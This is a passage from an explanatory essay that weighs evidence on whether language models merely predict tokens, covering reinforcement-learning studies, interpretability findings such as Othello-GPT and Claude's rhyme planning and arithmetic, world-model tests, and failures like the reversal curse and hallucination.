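Later experiments mostly support Yue and colleagues' findings but complicate the idea of sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a Qwen model with 14 billion weights solved in one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share it solved in 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. One model and a drop of 3.4 points are limited evidence for the paper's unqualified conclusion that such training "does not expand" what a model can do.

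Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise their model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. To find out where the gain came from, they first tried to get the same improvement from the base model by making its likely answers likelier. Their method aims to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and then rescale, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. This helped a little on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than exaggerate the base model's existing preferences. The most probable answer is often wrong, and the reward provides information about which answers are right.

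In another experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but the trained model's choice was substituted wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. This happened at about 4 percent of positions, or some 250 tokens in an average answer of 6,200, and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. The base model wrote the other 96 percent of the tokens, so it must already have been able to produce most of an answer once something guided it. But it could not have chosen the substitutions on its own. The trained model had to run at every step to identify where they belonged, and each one changed the text that the base model was continuing from.

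These studies used models that are small by current standards. Yue and colleagues did not include R1-Zero in their main experiments, and they leave open whether much longer training would give a different result. Sutskever said in 2025, based on Twitter posts, that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If that is right, results from a modest amount of training on a 4-billion-weight model may be weak evidence about the largest systems.

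Whether the base model "could already" solve a problem also depends on what "could" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they use realistic numbers. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who needs a correct answer and has no way to check all 256. If capability means what a system can reliably do, reinforcement learning clearly increased it in all these studies, even where the base model would sometimes have produced the same solutions.

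Neither outcome of this dispute helps the deflationist much. If reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, "it was trained to predict the next token" leaves out the training that produced them. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, those abilities came from pretraining, and next-token prediction was enough to produce sound solutions to hard competition problems. The deflationist could still hold that the base model reaches these solutions by recombining fragments of similar ones from its training text. The success rates are compatible with that, and the written derivations mostly are too.

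## What has been found inside trained models

Researchers can also examine the computation that produces a model's answers, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. This makes it possible to test the mechanism reading, the claim that a model works by surface word statistics alone. Anyone with a copy of the weights can read every number a network uses, but it is hard to work out what the numbers represent.

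### Probes and interventions

While a network processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every input. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations carry information about that fact.

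Even when a probe can extract information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with a network that learns from lists of moves in a board game. Suppose its activations preserve only the moves. A complex enough probe could learn the rules of the game during its own training, replay the moves and work out the position, even though the network never did. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by trying the same probe on an untrained network.

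A probe therefore gives correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers intervene by changing some activations and observing the effect on the output. In a simplified example from Goldstein and Levinstein, one number inside the network is 1 when a square holds a black disc, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it holds a white one. Researchers feed in a game that puts a black disc there, change the number to −1 and look at the moves the network now predicts. If those moves suit a board with a white disc on the square, the network relies on that number. The output has to change in the specific way the hypothesis predicts, because enough damage to almost any network will change its output.

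### Addition by rotation

One of the most thorough accounts of a learned mechanism concerns a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock that has 113 of them. Given two numbers and an equals sign, the network had to predict the next token. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

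The method it had learned is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 and 9, turn 210 degrees and then another 270. The total is 480 degrees, which is one full circle plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line. The sum wraps round on a circle without any extra step.

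The network has no hand to turn, so it stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which give the position of the hand's tip. Its later parts combine these numbers using the formula

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 210 and 270 degrees this gives (−0.87 × 0) − (−0.5 × −1) = −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The right answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours the neighbours would score 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart. The network solves this by using several hands that move at different speeds. Suppose a second hand on the 12-hour clock moves 150 degrees per hour. It turns 7 and 9 into 330 and 270 degrees, which add up to 600 and so come round to 240. It also puts 4 at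 240 degrees. Adding the scores from the two hands separates the right answer from its neighbours:

| Candidate answer | Score from the 30-degree hand | Score from the 150-degree hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five speeds, which Nanda and colleagues confirmed by altering its computations. Deleting any one of the five from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the five improved them, cutting the loss by 70 percent. When they removed the part of the activations that carries the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by spreading its probability evenly over the 113 answers.

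The network was trained only to predict one token, but it does something other than count which token follows which, because such counts could not supply answers to pairs it had never seen. At first it relied on stored answers. The rotation method took shape between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still did badly on new pairs. For much of its training, the network therefore contained both stored answers and an algorithm, and anyone who tested only its answers would have seen only the memorising. The stored answers later faded because training penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights overall. Without this penalty or a similar restraint, the networks never learned to generalise on this task.

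Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks learn an alternative to this "clock" algorithm for modular addition and named the alternative "pizza". One network can also run several methods in parallel.

Researchers can also miss a mechanism by looking for it in the wrong terms. Networks can learn to multiply in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around, but earlier analyses of these networks found a jumble of all possible frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition. On a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero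 is a power of 3. Multiplying 6 (the third power) by 5 (the fifth) therefore gives the eighth power, because 3 plus 5 is 8. The powers repeat every six steps, so the eighth is the same as the second, which is 2. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 6 times 5 is 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. When the researchers described the numbers by their powers, they could see that the network was multiplying by adding. Failing to find an orderly mechanism is therefore weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

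### A board that the model never saw

People who say that a model has learned about the world usually mean that it keeps track of a situation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model does this with Othello, a game where two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no board or rules, and nothing in the tokens indicates which squares are next to each other.

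After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open at C5. Its error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes, which were small neural networks, to read the state of each square from the activations. The best probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, while probes of the same kind on an untrained network were wrong about 26 percent of the time. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because they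 were trained to tell black discs from white, while the model records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right up to 99.6 percent of the time, against 75 percent for black and white.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe's output showed a different state for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. This also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model could not have copied those answers from its training games, because no such position occurs in them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got equally good results by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction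 to the activations.

The model doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. In the second half of a game, it often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could first be read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Interventions on the board representation in this half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

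### Rhymes, line breaks and sums in Claude

A chatbot is much harder to analyze than Othello-GPT, which models game transcripts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model that breaks its activations into "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features influence which, then tested these by weakening or strengthening features in the original model.

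In one experiment, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". The model produced one token at a time, but a representation of the last word affected which words came before it. This is evidence against the argument, which critics sometimes make, that a system that works this way cannot plan.

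Another Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025), examines a pure token-prediction task: predicting line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model can't see the page and receives only a sequence of tokens of different lengths. The study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in the current line and compares the count with the usual width.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains that a separate feature for each character count from 1 to 100 would be wasteful, while a single number that grew with each character would be too imprecise. The model instead places the counts along a coiled curve in six-dimensional space, and compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to another. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by intervening in the model, and also found strings of characters that disrupt the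 count. Word statistics alone could not predict the line breaks, because the same word may need a break before it on one line and not on the next.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, and another works out that the final digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. This differs from the method taught in schools, and it isn't a lookup in a list of stored sums. When the model was asked how it got the answer, though, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one.

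Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did. Their examples show that these mechanisms exist in the model, but not how typical they are.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

The best evidence for a messier picture also comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they ran the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then substituted these, one component at a time, into the run on "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if the substitution lowered the probability of 158, the correct answer, and raised that of 38, the answer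 to the other prompt. In the 8-billion-weight model, the components they identified accounted for 96 percent of its performance on average.

Within those components, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of the total, accounted for most of the arithmetic performance. A neuron here is a single number among a layer's activations. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers could assign 91 percent of the important neurons to heuristics like this one.

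The rules give the answer only when their effects are added together. Suppose, to simplify, that one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and a third to every number that ends in 8. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 percent, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. They also examined published intermediate versions of Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models, and found the same kind of mechanism from early in training onward. They saw no sign that the model had switched from stored answers to a single algorithm, as the small network had.

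Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. This is close to what many deflationists suspect, but it doesn't fit the mechanism reading as they usually state it. A rule that applies whenever a result lies between 150 and 180 is about quantities, and it covers thousands of problems that the model need not have seen.

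Each number up to 1,000 is a single token in these models, so their input doesn't contain the separate digits that column subtraction works on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits one at a time might use a different method. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found features like those of the rotation method in language models that add. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such features are one part of a larger collection.

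The difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm may be a matter of degree. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. If the estimate always narrows the answer down to ten consecutive numbers, exactly one of them has the right last digit, so the method never fails. If the estimate is sometimes a little worse, the same method is occasionally off by ten. How far to trust a model's arithmetic depends on how accurate its rules are and what range of problems they cover, whatever we call the method.

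### A taxi driver without a map

A system can make nearly perfect predictions without keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into the columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. So a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a system represents the board.

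They applied this lesson to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, computing routes between the start and end points of real rides and training transformers to predict the next turn. A model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route for 97 percent of the start and end pairs it had not seen in training. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the model's activations 91 percent of the time.

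Their own tests gave a different result. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored only 0.10 for treating such routes alike. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the model's strange map.

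Detours made the shortest-route model much less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. Replacing 10 percent lowered it to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time with half its turns replaced.

This contrast suggests that the training text matters as much as the objective. A model trained only on shortest routes seldom needs information about the streets off them, while a model trained on random walks does. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed their tests and handled forced moves, but a version trained on championship games did badly on both. The taxi results also show how little a successful probe can imply, since a probe can recover the car's current intersection from a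 model that does not correctly represent the streets leading out of it.

Large language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every three-person puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. Sometimes two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, so any further statement was consistent with both sets or with neither. GPT-4 often accepted a statement after one set but rejected it after the other, and it scored 0.21 on the test for treating the two sets alike. This is behavioural evidence from one kind of puzzle, and it doesn't show what happened inside GPT-4.

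### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and other colleagues (2025) then asked what a model takes from one task to another. Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew they move in ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and used the same law for tides and falling objects. The team trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets even in solar systems it had not seen.

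To find out whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised. In a board game, for example, researchers can randomly label each position 0 or 1 and train a model on a few labelled games. A model that organises games by their positions should then give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. For the planets, the new task was to predict the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. The model's predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems.

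In Othello, the models tended to group positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. This qualifies but does not contradict the earlier intervention results, which showed that a representation of the board affects which moves Othello-GPT predicts. During training, the model used the board only to find legal moves, so on a new task it may use the legal moves and not the rest of the board.

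*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's failure with the planets to how its data was split into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the model began training with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A model that cannot measure distances well cannot compute a force that depends on distance. In experiments on a simpler system, using far fewer intervals gave a much better map.

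Liu and colleagues then gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A model given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. When the researchers limited the input to the most recent positions, the model developed a representation of the force. This makes sense because under Newton's law two successive positions nearly determine the next one, while a longer history lets the model continue the curve without computing forces.

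This reply shows that the original failure was not inevitable for transformers. But Liu and colleagues no longer trained their successful models to predict tokens, and they chose the changes with Newton's law in mind. A language model's developers cannot tailor training in this way for every subject in its training text. The result also makes it harder to treat "world model" as a yes-or-no label. A network that fits ellipses has captured something true about planets, even though it does not represent gravity and could not be used to predict tides.

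### Which versions of the mechanism reading survive

The mechanism reading covers several claims of different strength, and the evidence affects them differently.

| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics | False | Interventions on the adding network and Othello-GPT |
| Large language models use only surface word statistics | False for at least one commercial model | Interventions on rhymes and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
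| A model may predict well by using many narrow rules that do not form a coherent whole | True in several cases | Arithmetic in Llama 3, taxi routes, planetary orbits |
| A given model solves a given problem by recombining stored fragments | Open until someone tests that case | None that covers problems in general |

The first two claims are about what such models can never do, so a single clear counterexample is enough to refute either one, and Othello-GPT's small size doesn't matter. The taxi model likewise refutes the optimists' general claim that good prediction requires a coherent model of the world, because it made excellent predictions without one, even after training on a large dataset.

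Small networks tell us less about which mechanism a large model uses for a particular task. The adding network was trained only on sums, and it went through the same few thousand of them many thousands of times. Sums contribute only a tiny part of a language model's loss, as the earlier calculation showed, so training pushes it much less toward a complete method. On the other hand, its training text is far more varied than shortest taxi routes, and variety helped in the taxi and Othello experiments. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

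Some findings recur in both small and large models. Rotation appears in the adding network and in Claude's character counts, and incoherent treatment of equivalent situations appears in the taxi models and in GPT-4. But Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and more capable models have since replaced them. Newer models may have better mechanisms for the same tasks, or just more rules.

Most of these studies also look at what a network does to produce a single token, but when a model writes out its working, that text becomes part of the mechanism. A model that answers "226 − 68 =" with a bag of heuristics could instead write out a column subtraction, using its heuristics only for single digits, where they are probably most reliable. The whole process would then be an algorithm, even though no step inside the network was one.

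## Failures that the prediction objective explains

People usually say "it just predicts the next token" about something a model has already done. The description is more useful for predicting which tasks a model will get wrong, particularly if the mistakes would otherwise be surprising. Several groups of researchers have made such predictions with some success, but each had to add a good deal to the description before they could predict anything from it.

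### Working forward from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use a method from biology and cognitive science. They ask what problem shaped a system and use the answer to guess its strengths and weaknesses. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried food. A system shaped by one problem can also have trouble when it is used for another. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and walking upright strains it, which is one reason so many people have back pain.

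In "Embers of Autoregression", McCoy and colleagues looked for flaws that arise because language models are trained to predict internet text but then used for other tasks, such as decoding messages or sorting lists. "Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves on other tasks.

Their main prediction is that a model will do better when the right answer is likely text than when it is unlikely text, even if the task has only one right answer. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

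$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The last term is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. When only one output fits the input, the first term on the right is zero for all the others, so the last term makes no difference. But a trained network's estimates are never perfect, so several outputs seem possible to some degree, and the last term helps determine which one the network produces.

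Their standard example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence about people whose names were "chanted for security reasons". Its knowledge of the cipher favours "chanted" by 20 to 1, but in that sentence "changed" is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary English. (Both numbers are invented.) The odds in favour of the wrong word are then

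$$\frac{1}{20} \times 1{,}000 = 50.$$

GPT-4 wrote "changed" for "chanted" in this sentence. If the right word had been "changed", it would also have been the more likely word in English, and the same imperfect knowledge of the cipher would have been enough. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, reports that when the researchers replaced a single word in an ordinary sentence with a less likely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

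McCoy and colleagues analyze language models at Marr's computational level. They describe the errors to expect from an imperfect system that predicts text well, but do not claim that a model multiplies these two probabilities internally.

### The cipher experiments

To test the prediction, the researchers enciphered three sets of sentences by shifting their letters. The first set came from a news site. In the second, they replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. In the third, they also shuffled the word order, which gave strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Shifting the letters back works equally well on all three sets, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the jumbled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 percent if the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it was an unlikely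 one.

They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on several such pairs from the 2023 study.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
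| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Sort numbers (both versions common) | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many worked examples. The last row is a control. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order come up about equally often, and accuracy on those two is nearly the same. So a general difficulty with sorting backwards doesn't explain the lower accuracy on reverse alphabetical order.

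Difficulty doesn't easily explain the cipher results. GPT-4 scored 76 percent with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar made famous, but 2 percent with a shift of 2, which involves less counting. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could presumably decode 2 as well. Missing information about the letters in its tokens can't be the reason either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words.

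Frequency explains the broad pattern but not the exact order. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in web text, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from the web collection they counted. Their 2024 version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 did best at 13 but also did well on some rare shifts, which indicates that some models learn a more general method than others.

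Their account also predicts that an unlikely input should cause trouble mainly when the model needs to have seen that particular input before to handle it. The probability of the input made little or no difference on most tasks, but it made a large difference when the task was to give a public figure's date of birth, which nobody can work out from the name.

McCoy and colleagues make two qualifications that people who cite the study often omit. They claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them, and they used plain prompts although they knew that asking models to work step by step raises accuracy. They also say that objectives other than next-token prediction would produce these effects. Any system that models the probabilities of text should favour likely text, and any system that learns from examples should do better on common tasks.

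### Do newer models still show the pattern?

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a good test because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to solve problems through a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks. It did much better than the older models, especially on rare versions of the tasks. For instance, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy.

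o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. Task frequency no longer had much effect on its scores, but they were so high that there was little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. On shift ciphers with less probable sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it got almost all of them right.

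McCoy and colleagues take this as support for their method, since o1's developers trained it both to predict text and to reason, and its behaviour shows signs of both. That is a fair reading, but many results would fit an account that explains improvements by one part of training and remaining faults by another. It would have counted against this account if o1 had done no better than the older models, or if its remaining errors had been unrelated to probability.

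*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the effect. GPT-4o had to decode the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which should produce "rakibo zlmqwe". It worked through the letters correctly but then gave the answer as "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first word with a similar English word and leaving the second, which resembles nothing in English, correct. Writing out the steps therefore doesn't remove the effect if the model departs from them in its final answer. Better instructions do help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of generating instructions that describe a strategy for a whole task, reports larger gains on rare shifts than on common ones.

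McCoy and colleagues found that models counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of 10, a kind of number that is more common in text. Dai and Fan (2026) provide evidence about more recent models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave 205 models strings of identical items separated by commas and asked how many items there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, was almost always right up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. When models were tested beyond their counting capacity, many of their wrong answers were round numbers whatever the true count, as the earlier work would suggest.

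The prediction objective explains why a model that cannot count would favour round numbers, but it doesn't explain why one model loses count at 50 and another at 317. Changing the separator from a comma to a section sign lowered one frontier model's capacity from 89 to 19. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that written notes help only when a model can tie them to a recognisable place in the text, which identical items don't provide. Using a counting program has a limit too, because the model must first copy the string into a tool call, and both models they tested this way began to make copying errors after a few hundred items.

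### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

Another failure follows more specifically from training on text in a fixed order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then complete such statements when given the name, but when asked questions such as "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", they gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

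The loss function explains why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" raises the probability of "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of". The loss has no term for the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" after "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is", because that text never appeared in training. The two statements are logically equivalent, but an update that improves one prediction need not improve the other. People have a mild form of this difficulty when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

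Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the tests with invented facts, where the researchers controlled everything the models read about those facts. Far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and her name may be a poor cue for that reason alone.

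The failure affects facts that a model learns in training and must recall from its weights. Models can still reverse a relation stated in the prompt. If the prompt includes "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", they easily answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"

Researchers have since reduced the reversal curse by changing the part of training that causes it. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both its original and reversed word order, keeping names and similar phrases intact in the reversed text. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line from a Chinese poem, their model was nearly as good at supplying the preceding line as the following one. GPT-4o was much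 better at supplying the following line than the preceding one, and did worse than their model on the preceding line. Simpler remedies are to include more training text that states a fact in both directions or to let the model search for the fact. These results make sense if the curse comes from the direction of the training text, but not if it comes from a general inability to understand identity.

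### Why a good text predictor makes things up

Hallucinations, or fluent false statements, are the failure users notice most. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, argues that pretraining makes some hallucinations unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

They start by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to classify statements as valid or invalid, on a test where half the items are true and half are random errors. Anyone with a perfect generator could build a good classifier from it by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability and rejecting the others. So if no classifier can do well on some class of statements, no generator with sensible probabilities can avoid errors on it. In a simple case, the relation is

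$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid answers}}{\text{number of wrong answers}} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies in a particular way.

If someone never appears in the training text, a model has no information about their birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The classifier in the proof accepts an answer only if its probability is above 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Since true statements make up half of the test, it misclassifies half the items. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

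How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which we can estimate from the facts it mentions only once. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So a new statement from the same source has about a 20 percent chance of concerning someone whose birthday the model has never read. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess the ones it hasn't read, and it should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays from that source wrong. The model may well remember the facts mentioned once, but their number indicates how many facts never appear. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

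A base model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but the pretraining loss penalizes a model that writes this more often than its training text does. Suppose the text states a date that the model can't know. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. One that puts 90 percent on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of ln 3,650, or about 8.2.

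Kalai and colleagues think finished systems could still avoid hallucination, because post-training could teach a model to abstain. They think it often hasn't because of how developers grade models. Most of the major tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 percent sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so the best strategy is always to guess. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess at 50 percent confidence then loses 1 point on average, while an answer at 90 percent confidence gains 0.6.

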